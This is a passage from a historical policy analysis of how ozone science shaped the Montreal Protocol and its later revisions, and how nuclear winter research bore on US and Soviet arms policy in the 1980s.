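UKRI, Britain's public research funder, takes the opposite view, that the discovery led directly to the protocol. It cites a 2015 analysis in which the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if Farman and his colleagues had not found the hole when they did. UKRI does not say who commissioned the analysis, but it has an interest in the result because it funds the British Antarctic Survey.

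The estimate cannot be tested, and what is known about the other teams makes it hard to accept. NASA had submitted its findings five months before the British paper appeared and presented them three months after. A Japanese researcher had reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station in 1984. Schmidt argues that one of these groups would soon have announced the hole, with much the same effect on the talks. A delay of five to ten years would be more plausible if everyone had missed the hole, but governments would still have had their timetable from 1985.

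Two other developments help explain why the United States became more ambitious. In 1986 about 150 scientists from various countries completed the assessment that Watson chaired, which gave the negotiating governments a shared body of evidence. An environmental group had also sued the EPA, and a court ordered the agency to issue a proposed decision by 1 December 1987 on whether to regulate CFCs further at home. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act on relatively little proof of harm.

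This changed the administration's choice. Without a treaty, it was no longer likely that nobody would cut CFCs, because Congress or the courts might force American companies to do so while their foreign competitors carried on. Even an official who doubted the science therefore had reason to prefer joint cuts.

### The cost-benefit memo of May 1987

On 15 May 1987, five days before the cabinet meeting, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers sent the White House a short calculation of what controls would be worth. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) started from the EPA's projections of ozone loss and skin cancer. These projections came from models of gradual global depletion that did not predict the Antarctic hole.

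Moore considered a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut. The EPA estimated that this would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Skin cancer was killing about 9,000 Americans a year, so this equaled about 110 years of deaths at that rate. Moore valued the lives saved at $1,328 billion in 1987 dollars, or about $1.3 million each, after discounting benefits far in the future.

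Industry estimated that a freeze would cost about $1 billion by 2000. The EPA expected a 30% reduction to cost up to $4 billion over the same period. Using the EPA's higher estimate, Moore concluded that the freeze and the 20% cut together would cost no more than $13 billion. Dividing $1,328 billion by $13 billion gives 102, which he rounded to a ratio of 100 to 1.

The projections were uncertain, but even if the EPA had overstated the deaths tenfold, the controls would still have been worth ten times what they cost. Moore also left out nonfatal cancers, cataracts and crop damage, and counting them would have raised the estimated benefits.

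He did assume that people would not change their behavior. Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, suggested that they could wear hats and sunglasses instead, and newspapers mocked the idea when it leaked. The economic council's talking points for the May meeting contain an answer to this kind of objection, which is that people value going outside freely, so having to avoid the sun would itself be a loss.

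A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, but this was only about 7% of the benefits of the whole package. Moore thought this cut was probably justified too, but noted that the parties would have time to review the science first.

| Estimate | Controls | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, May 1987 (1987 dollars) | Freeze and 20% cut | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion |
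| EPA, August 1988 (1985 dollars) | Freeze on CFCs only | $3,314 billion | $7 billion |
| EPA, August 1988 | Terms like those of the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| EPA, August 1988 | The same terms, carried out by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

The EPA valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits at 2% a year. When it raised this rate to 6%, the benefits from preventing cancer deaths were still about 12 times the costs.

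Sunstein relied on the EPA's figures when he concluded that the United States would have gained by acting alone. But the agency published them almost a year after the signing, so they cannot show what the administration believed during the negotiations. In May 1987 officials wrote that American controls alone would not effectively protect the ozone layer, since the country accounted for only 27% of world CFC use. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) that other producers would then get "a free ride." By its own estimates at the time, the administration had a stronger reason to insist on a treaty than the later figures suggest.

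### Reagan's decision

The administration was divided over whether to abandon its existing position. Since November 1986 American negotiators had been under instructions to seek a freeze, followed by cuts of up to 95%. In early 1987 Hodel and officials from several other departments began to question both the science and the cost, as the National Security Archive (2024) recounts from declassified papers. One White House staff member complained that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

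George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned that a reversal would damage the country's credibility abroad and might lead to controls on American companies alone. The cabinet meeting of 20 May did not settle the matter. In a briefing paper of 9 June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) still described "deep agency divisions." Moore's calculation strengthened the case for a treaty because it came from economists who disliked regulation. They told the president that they had been "initially skeptical" and had changed their minds after studying the data.

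President Reagan met the cabinet on 18 June and wrote in his diary that evening, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had chosen among the options that the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee in charge, had set out for him:

- Every department supported a freeze at 1986 levels, and he approved it.
- Most departments wanted the 20% cut to follow automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted against it. Interior wanted a vote in favor first, and the White House science office wanted no scheduled cut. Reagan chose the automatic cut.
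- Only the EPA and the State Department wanted the further 30% cut to be automatic as well. Reagan sided with them.
- Interior and two White House offices wanted credit for the American aerosol ban of 1978. The State Department said that this would stall the talks, and Reagan rejected it.

Nobody has fully explained Reagan's decision. The National Security Archive points to Shultz's interventions and the cost-benefit study, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives that month. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan supported environmental measures, especially once it was clear that business backed them and that substitutes would have a market.

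The economic study explains the freeze and the first cut better than the further 30% cut. It made a strong case for the first two, which most of the cabinet supported anyway. Reagan overruled nearly everyone on the further 30%, but Moore had not said whether that cut should be automatic. Shultz's department had argued that it should be, so the department's influence more likely explains Reagan's decision.

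### The terms of the treaty

The United States, 23 other countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and are used mostly in fire extinguishers. The parties agreed to the following limits, all measured against 1986:

| Starting date | Limit |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs frozen |
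| About 1992 | Halons frozen |
| July 1993 | CFCs 20% lower |
| July 1998 | CFCs 50% lower |

The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it, much as Reagan had wanted. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay the limits by ten years. Benedick had met some indifference among them. An Indian diplomat had told him early on that this was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

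Other terms made free riding less attractive, whatever the science showed. The parties agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. The treaty would enter into force only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a large producer willing to cut only if others did could ratify without having to cut while most of its competitors did not.

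The size of the cuts also suggests that the governments acted mainly on models of gradual ozone loss. In the EPA's models, even a freeze would reduce the expected depletion by the end of the 21st century from about 50% to about 8%, so halving CFC use looked like ample protection. A government convinced that CFCs had caused the ozone hole would have needed to ask for much larger cuts. CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept accumulating under a 50% cut, and even holding it at its existing level would have made the hole permanent. During the negotiations, scientists were still flying research aircraft into the hole to find its cause, and NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

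## The 1988 ozone findings and the phase-out of CFCs

Governments agreed to stop using CFCs altogether less than three years after agreeing to halve their use. In the meantime, scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole and found that ozone was also thinning over North America, Europe and northern Asia. Engineers had concluded that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. Both developments made a phase-out more attractive, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

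### The flights into the ozone hole

In August 1987 about 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, near the southern tip of Chile, for a series of research flights over Antarctica, according to Zurer, in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*. *Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, a page by NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the Chemical Manufacturers Association as a sponsor, alongside NASA and other public bodies. The chemical industry was therefore helping to pay for a test of whether its own products had caused the ozone hole.

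According to NOAA, the flights were meant to test the chemical explanation of the ozone hole against the main alternative, a change in air circulation. Only the chemical explanation required unusually large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms when chlorine attacks ozone.

A NASA research plane flew into the ozone hole at about 18 kilometers and measured chlorine monoxide and ozone. NOAA's *Research Overview* compares the readings from two of the flights. On 23 August, at the end of the polar night, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65° S while ozone stayed level. On 16 September, after the sun had returned, ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose.

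*Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) reports ozone and chlorine monoxide measurements from ten flights. In late August, the air with high chlorine monoxide had lost about 15% of its ozone. By late September, it had lost 75%, and chlorine monoxide had reached 500 times its normal level.

The September readings alone could have meant that the plane had crossed into a different body of air that happened to contain more chlorine monoxide and less ozone. The August flight makes this unlikely, because the same region already had high chlorine monoxide then but still had most of its ozone.

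The flights and laboratory experiments also explained why the loss was so much worse over Antarctica than elsewhere. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), published by the UN's weather agency, describes the process:

1. In winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and isolate the air inside, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere.
2. Most of the chlorine from CFCs is normally bound up in long-lived compounds that do not attack ozone. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, these compounds react and release chlorine in more reactive forms.
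3. Other reactions remove nitrogen compounds that would otherwise help to bind the chlorine again.
4. When sunlight returns in September, the reactive chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

There was enough reactive chlorine and bromine over Antarctica to account for 60% to 100% of the rapid ozone loss measured in September 1987. *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, a later review based on better-calibrated measurements, treats this comparison as separate evidence because it tests whether the chemistry was fast enough to cause the loss, not just whether reactive chlorine and ozone varied together.

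The weather still affected how much ozone disappeared each year. The 1988 ozone hole was much shallower than the 1987 one, possibly because the stratosphere was warmer and had fewer clouds.

### Ozone loss over the northern hemisphere

Research flights over Antarctica, which has no permanent population, showed that CFCs were destroying ozone there. In March 1988 a second group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had also declined over the countries that made and used most of the world's CFCs.

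NASA had set up the panel with other agencies in October 1986, partly to check a claim that satellite data showed ozone falling by about 1% a year worldwide. More than 100 scientists took part. The *Introduction* to their report explains that they reanalyzed nearly all the existing measurements instead of only reviewing published papers.

The claim about the satellites was wrong. The instruments used a plate to diffuse sunlight, and it had deteriorated in space at a rate nobody could determine. Earlier analysts had made incorrect assumptions about the deterioration and so exaggerated the ozone loss. After the panel corrected the satellite data using ground readings, the data showed a total decline of 2% or 3% between late 1978 and late 1985. The sun had also become less active over those years, which could explain 0.7 to 2 percentage points of the decline.

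Ground stations had a longer record than the satellite. After subtracting the effects of the solar cycle and of a regular shift in tropical winds, the panel found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0%. The American officials who briefed the cabinet in May 1987 had been right to suspect the satellite's sensor, but they had been wrong to say that ground stations showed no trend.

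The panel was more cautious about the cause of the northern losses than about the cause of the ozone hole, writing that the increase in CFCs and other gases might explain them "wholly, or in part." The northern losses were greatest in winter, when sunlight there is weakest. But they occurred at latitudes that include most of the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, so the governments that would have to make the largest cuts now had measurements of ozone loss over their own populations.

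### DuPont's reversal

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to stop making them. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts and that nobody had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March. On 24 March, DuPont said it would stop production as substitutes became available. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also puts the reversal three weeks after the refusal.

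The panel's findings came between the two decisions and partly addressed Heckert's objection. The Antarctic results had been public since the previous autumn but had not persuaded the company. DuPont also had reason to trust the panel, because Mack McFarland, the company's principal science adviser on CFCs, was a member.

Producers also had a commercial reason to accept a phase-out. In 1987 a group of experts working for the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Few customers would pay that much while another company still offered CFCs, so a producer that invested in substitutes could gain from a ban that applied to everyone. This may explain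 why DuPont could accept a phase-out, but the outlook for substitutes probably did not change enough in three weeks to explain the timing.

Haas argued in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drawing on more than 35 interviews, that scientists had their greatest effect by influencing the US government and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for other governments and companies. The European Community's behavior fits this argument. It had resisted deep cuts in 1987, but after the head of the EPA called for a total ban in September 1988, its twelve members agreed in March 1989 to ban CFCs by the end of the century. But by then the Europeans had also seen the panel's findings, so the order of events does not show whether the science or DuPont's decision did more to persuade them.

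### What the assessment panels found in 1989

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. In October 1988 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Andersen and his colleagues credit UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, with keeping governments from censoring the findings. Andersen co-chaired the technology panel, so he is not an impartial judge of its independence.

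UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the panels' results for the governments. The atmosphere then contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, already above the ozone hole's threshold of about two. The scientists calculated what would happen under five sets of controls, assuming that every country complied:

| Controls | Chlorine in 2050, parts per billion | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|
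| The 1987 limits | About 8 | As bad or worse |
| CFC phase-out by 2000 | About 6 | As bad or worse |
| CFC phase-out and a freeze on methyl chloroform, a solvent | About 4.5 | About the same |
| Phase-out of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, another chlorine compound | About 3.5 | Unchanged |
| The same phase-outs, with fewer and less harmful chlorine-based substitutes | Slightly below 3 | Could disappear after 2100 |

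The 1987 treaty would therefore have slowed the growth of the problem without solving it, even if every country had complied. A complete ban on CFCs would not have been enough either, because other chemicals would have kept adding chlorine to the atmosphere. Each further year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would have added about five years to the time needed for chlorine to fall below two parts per billion.

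The models predicted that under the 1987 limits, high latitudes would lose another 7% to 11% of their ozone by 2050, or 3.5% to 7% if rising carbon dioxide cooled the stratosphere. These figures probably understated the danger because the models left out the reactions on polar clouds. The panels expected every 1% loss of ozone to increase cases of the more common, less dangerous skin cancers by 3% and to cause cataracts that would blind 100,000 more people worldwide.

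The technology panel found that countries could cut their use of the five CFCs in the treaty by 95% to 98% by 2000. Most of the remainder would go to existing refrigerators and car air conditioners. The panel expected changes in products and processes to cover 60% of the demand for CFCs by 2000. Electronics factories, for example, could clean circuit boards with water or alcohol, or change their methods so that the boards did not need cleaning. Chemical substitutes would cover the other 40%. Most of these would be HCFCs, which contain some chlorine but break down much sooner than CFCs.

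The first 50% reduction, the amount the 1987 treaty required, would have little or no net cost. The last reductions might be very expensive, especially if governments forced companies to scrap equipment in much less than ten years. The economics panel judged the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to be "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs but, unlike the EPA in 1988, declined to put a dollar value on those benefits.

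The estimated harm had therefore risen while the estimated cost of avoiding it had fallen. Either change could have led a government to prefer a phase-out to the 50% cut, and the negotiators received both estimates in the same document.

### London and Copenhagen

Governments met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty. They agreed on a full phase-out of CFCs, added other chemicals, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved most of the deadlines forward. The main limits for developed countries were:

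| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% cut by 1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from about 1992 | Phase-out by 2000, except essential uses | Phase-out by 1994, except essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |
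| HCFCs | None | No binding limit | Freeze from 1996, phase-out by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | None | None | Freeze from 1995 |

The London terms suggest that both atmospheric and technological evidence influenced governments. Governments agreed to ban methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride because scientists had calculated that their chlorine would keep the ozone hole open, and substitutes made the ban affordable. The 2000 deadline for CFCs matched what the technology panel considered feasible, though a government that looked only at the atmosphere would have wanted an earlier date.

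Before the Copenhagen meeting, UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) reported the first evidence of significant ozone loss outside the polar regions in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. Scientists now attributed much of the loss at middle latitudes to chlorine and bromine. Even if every country carried out the London agreement, they expected chlorine to peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000 and middle latitudes to lose about as much ozone in the 1990s as in the 1980s. World use of CFCs was already 40% below its 1986 level, and developed countries were on course to halve their use in 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule.

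On 3 February 1992, NASA announced that its aircraft had measured record levels of chlorine monoxide over eastern Canada and northern New England, and warned that an ozone hole might open over populated parts of the north. Three days later, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs. On 11 February, President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

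No Arctic ozone hole opened in the spring of 1992 because the stratosphere warmed early enough to prevent a severe loss. The Arctic stratosphere usually warms before the sunlight returns, whereas the Antarctic stratosphere warms afterward. WMO had described this difference in 1989, after flights over the Arctic found up to 100 times the usual amount of reactive chlorine but no clear loss of ozone.

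The warning affected the timing of the American decision. It explains the Copenhagen agreement less well, because governments knew by November that the hole had not appeared. They still had the evidence of ozone losses at middle latitudes and of falling CFC use, neither of which depended on what happened over the Arctic that winter.

### Changing the limits without a new treaty

Governments could tighten the limits so quickly partly because the treaty has a procedure called adjustment. If a chemical is already on the treaty's list, the parties can change its limits or deadlines by a decision at their regular meeting. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, but the rules agreed in London require it to include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision takes effect about six months after formal notice and binds every party,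 including those that voted against it.

Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The phase-out of CFCs already on the list was therefore an adjustment, while the limits on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride required an amendment. Andersen and his colleagues count six adjustments and five amendments between 1990 and 2016.

This procedure made free riding harder, since a government could not escape a stricter deadline by refusing to ratify it. It also made the weak limits of 1987 easier to accept for governments that wanted deeper cuts, because they could seek them later with better evidence, without negotiating a new treaty.

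The parties have also used these powers to protect the climate. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs after a group of scientists calculated how much this would benefit the climate. In 2016 they agreed to reduce HFCs, substitutes that contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases.

### The unexplained CFC-11 emissions

All countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the amount of CFC-11, a chemical once widely used in foam, in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but these leaks should have been shrinking. The team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably producing the chemical again.

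Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

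The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, and China inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and expanded its own monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the increase. The scientists had shown that some producers were breaking the rules, though they had not changed anyone's estimate of how harmful CFCs were. Evidence of rule-breaking matters to governments that will restrain themselves only if others do the same.

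Monitoring has also exposed a gap in the treaty, which allows companies to use CFCs as raw materials for other chemicals on the assumption that little escapes. The 2022 scientific assessment found higher emissions of some of these CFCs than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### The state of the ozone layer

The scientific panel still produces an assessment every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next full report. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

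The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the ozone layer's recovery. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the greater loss to the weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track.

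## Nuclear winter and the arms race

The evidence for nuclear winter comes from computer models, supported by what scientists know about forest fires, volcanic eruptions and the burning of Hiroshima. Only a nuclear war could test the theory directly, whereas scientists could fly into the ozone hole to find out whether CFCs had caused it. When researchers announced the first detailed calculations in October 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons between them. Within eight years the two governments had signed two treaties to reduce their arsenals. Some scientists have given nuclear winter part of the credit, but it is hard to show that the theory changed what either government wanted.

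### From burning cities to a colder climate

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, reviewed the research from 1982 to 2020 for the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. They describe the process in roughly these steps:

1. The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings and whatever else will burn. The blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical wiring. Several studies assume that each bomb burns 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima.
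2. The fires turn a small share of the fuel into smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the smoke upward, while rain washes some of it out. Smoke rises highest from a firestorm, a fire so intense that winds blow into it from every direction and feed a single central column.
4. Sunlight heats the soot, which can lift it further, into the stratosphere. Rain does not reach that high, so the soot can stay for years and spread around the world.
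5. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land below cools and less rain falls.

If a fire is too weak to lift its smoke into the stratosphere, most of the soot falls out within days or weeks and the climate hardly changes.

Earlier studies of nuclear war had covered fallout, dust and ozone loss. In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke but did not calculate how much it would cool the surface.

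### The 1983 study and its critics

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how a nuclear war would affect the climate in a paper in the journal *Science* in December 1983. In their baseline case, the superpowers exploded 10,400 weapons with a combined force of 5,000 megatons, about a third of their arsenals. A month later, the average land temperature in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen to about −20 °C. It was still below normal when the calculation ended, after 300 days.

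In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan gave the assumptions behind the smoke estimate. Fires would burn 12,000 square kilometers of inner cities, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimeter, and 1.1% of the fuel would rise as smoke, which works out at about 13 million tonnes. They would also burn 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs, with 1.5 grams per square centimeter, and 3.6% of that fuel would become smoke, adding about 124 million tonnes.

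The total of 137 million tonnes is above the roughly 100 million at which Sagan expected severe cooling to begin. If the suburbs produced only half as much smoke, the total would be about 75 million tonnes, below that level unless forest fires made up the difference. Nobody had good measurements of how much of a modern suburb would burn.

The study's more surprising result came from a much smaller war, in which the superpowers exploded 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons each over the centers of 100 cities, using less than 1% of the explosive power of their strategic arsenals. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell to a few percent of normal, as in the baseline case, and land temperatures temporarily fell by at least about 10 °C, the typical drop in an ice age. Governments had exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests before 1963 without any such effect, but those tests were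 spread over many years and took place mostly above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

Critics focused on the study's one-dimensional model, which calculated how conditions changed with height but not from place to place. It could not represent the oceans, which hold a lot of heat and would keep nearby land warmer. It also spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere from the start, which made temperatures fall too quickly. Sagan acknowledged the problem with the oceans and estimated that a three-dimensional model would reduce the cooling by about 30%. But he argued that other simplifications made the results too mild, because soot heated by the sun might stay in the air longer than it did in the model.

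Three-dimensional models gave milder results. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be smaller and shorter than the 1983 study had found, more like autumn than winter. "Nuclear autumn" became a popular phrase among skeptics, though it understated the danger. Improved models in the early 1990s still showed the land cooling by 10 to 20 °C, according to Scouras and colleagues. Sagan had reported that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would eliminate American wheat and corn production.

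In 1983, an internal study at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, found that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the continents by up to 30 °C, as Portside (2024) reported after the study's release.

### Sagan's threshold

Sagan used the results to argue that a first strike would be suicidal "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate." To destroy the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts, an attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all. That is more than the threshold for a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

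He concluded that the world should cut its arsenals by more than 90%, to below the threshold. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands, so a 90% cut would have left 1,800. Since nobody knew exactly where the threshold lay, he thought prudent governments should aim below the bottom of his range. He believed this would still leave enough weapons to deter an attack, because in the 1950s and 1960s governments had considered about 1,000 warheads sufficient.

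The claim about a first strike is weaker if the attacker avoids cities. Sagan estimated that a few hundred explosions over cities could produce enough smoke for severe cooling, but that it would take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level to do the same mainly with dust from missile silos. An attack on silos alone might stay below that number. Sagan replied that many other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, were so close to cities or forests that attacking them could start large fires.

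Sagan also saw that governments might respond by changing their weapons instead of giving them up. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three meters into the ground before exploding would dig a crater about 60 meters across, enough to destroy a silo, and would start few fires. Several thousand of these might not cause a nuclear winter. He considered them dangerous because they would allow a first strike that spared the attacker's own climate.

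### What the finding did to the payoffs

Suppose a government would gain 10 by destroying its rival's forces but lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated. Attacking is worth −990 if retaliation is certain. If peace is worth 0, attacking is better than peace only when the chance of retaliation is below 1%. Neither superpower could expect the chance to be that low, because both kept missile submarines at sea that a first strike could not reliably destroy.

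If a nuclear winter lowered the attacker's payoff by another 1,000, attacking would be worth −1,990 with retaliation and −990 without it. A leader who expected retaliation had already ranked attacking last, so the finding would reverse the ranking only for a leader who thought he could strike first and almost certainly escape retaliation. President Reagan does not seem to have been such a leader. In a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the study, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

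A government could also accept that using nuclear weapons would be disastrous and still want to own many of them. The US and Soviet governments kept large arsenals to deter attack and to have something to trade in negotiations, and the prospect of nuclear winter did not make the weapons less useful for either purpose. Some strategists even thought it strengthened deterrence by making war more frightening, which was a reason to leave the arsenals alone.

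The threshold made moderate cuts nearly useless for protecting the climate. Halving the 18,000 strategic warheads would have left 9,000, more than four times the top of Sagan's range. Neither superpower could bring the total below 2,000 alone, even by giving up all its weapons. If both had believed in the threshold and given it more weight than their other reasons for keeping weapons, they would have been in an assurance game, each willing to make very deep cuts if the other did.

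But the top of Sagan's range for the threshold was four times the bottom, and such uncertainty usually prevents this kind of coordination, as Barrett showed for climate treaties. Very deep cuts would also have made cheating more rewarding, because a few hundred hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has only a few hundred left.

### The Pentagon and missile defense

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Pentagon to assess what it meant for policy. In his March 1985 reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Secretary of Defense Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke and dust could cool the surface much as the scientists had described, but said nobody could predict by how much or for how long, "even in gross terms."

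He had good grounds for saying so. A new study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities had found 30 times less smoke from burning countryside in July than the 1983 paper had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. But the study did not cover city fires, which were the more important source of soot.

Weinberger concluded that existing policy was sound. He wrote that the United States did not target civilian populations and that, over about 20 years, it had cut the number of its weapons by some 30% and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. These reductions had begun before anyone was studying nuclear winter, so the finding cannot explain them. A policy of sparing civilians would not necessarily have kept cities from burning either, because, as Sagan had pointed out, military plans also covered factories, refineries and railways, most of them in or near cities.

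The report used the finding to support the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Weinberger argued that even a simple defense might protect the climate more than any arms cuts the Soviets were likely to accept soon. Sagan had already rejected this reasoning. By optimistic estimates, 5% to 30% of missiles would get through, so an exchange of all 18,000 strategic warheads would cause 900 to 5,400 explosions.

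Reagan took nuclear winter seriously enough to mention it in public. Archive footage from Retro Report, a producer of news documentaries, shows him saying in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought no one would win a nuclear war, and referring to nuclear winter by name. He also cited it as a reason for missile defense, which he had proposed seven months before scientists announced the nuclear winter results.

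In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil found that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically to the nuclear winter finding. Hawks cited it to support missile defense, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and plans for limited nuclear strikes, while doves used it to argue for arms control or complete disarmament. A third group, which they called the "pragmatic Center," responded more flexibly.

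The nuclear winter finding led the government to pay for research. The Pentagon's spending on the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. In 1985 its consultants warned that evacuating people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. But Weinberger had reported that the civil defense agency saw no reason to change its plans until scientists knew more.

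### The Soviet response

The official Soviet position was that scientists had adequately proved the theory of nuclear winter and that such a winter would be disastrous for all humanity. Soviet officials used the theory to attack the American idea that a nuclear war could remain limited. Leon Goure, an American political scientist, testified to Congress in 1984 that the only policy conclusion Soviet sources drew was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defense.

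Weinberger described the Soviet campaign as propaganda. He complained that Soviet scientists had run worst-case assumptions through an obsolete American climate model and presented the results as independent confirmation. He had an interest in discrediting them, but his complaint about the model was specific, and it meant that agreement between Soviet and American calculations was weaker evidence than it seemed.

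American intelligence analysts were more cautious. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (December 1984), released by the Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, reported that they understood Soviet research fairly well but did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. This uncertainty weakened Sagan's argument, because nuclear winter can deter an attack only if the potential attacker believes it would happen. Weinberger therefore refused to rely on this deterrent. Congress told the administration to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union, which might have given both governments a common estimate.

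### Did nuclear winter influence the treaties?

Nuclear winter research most plausibly influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. One of his advisers was the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, whom Sagan had thanked for helping to organize Soviet studies of nuclear winter. Velikhov could therefore tell Gorbachev about the finding directly. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov on arms control, told Retro Report that Gorbachev has testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race.

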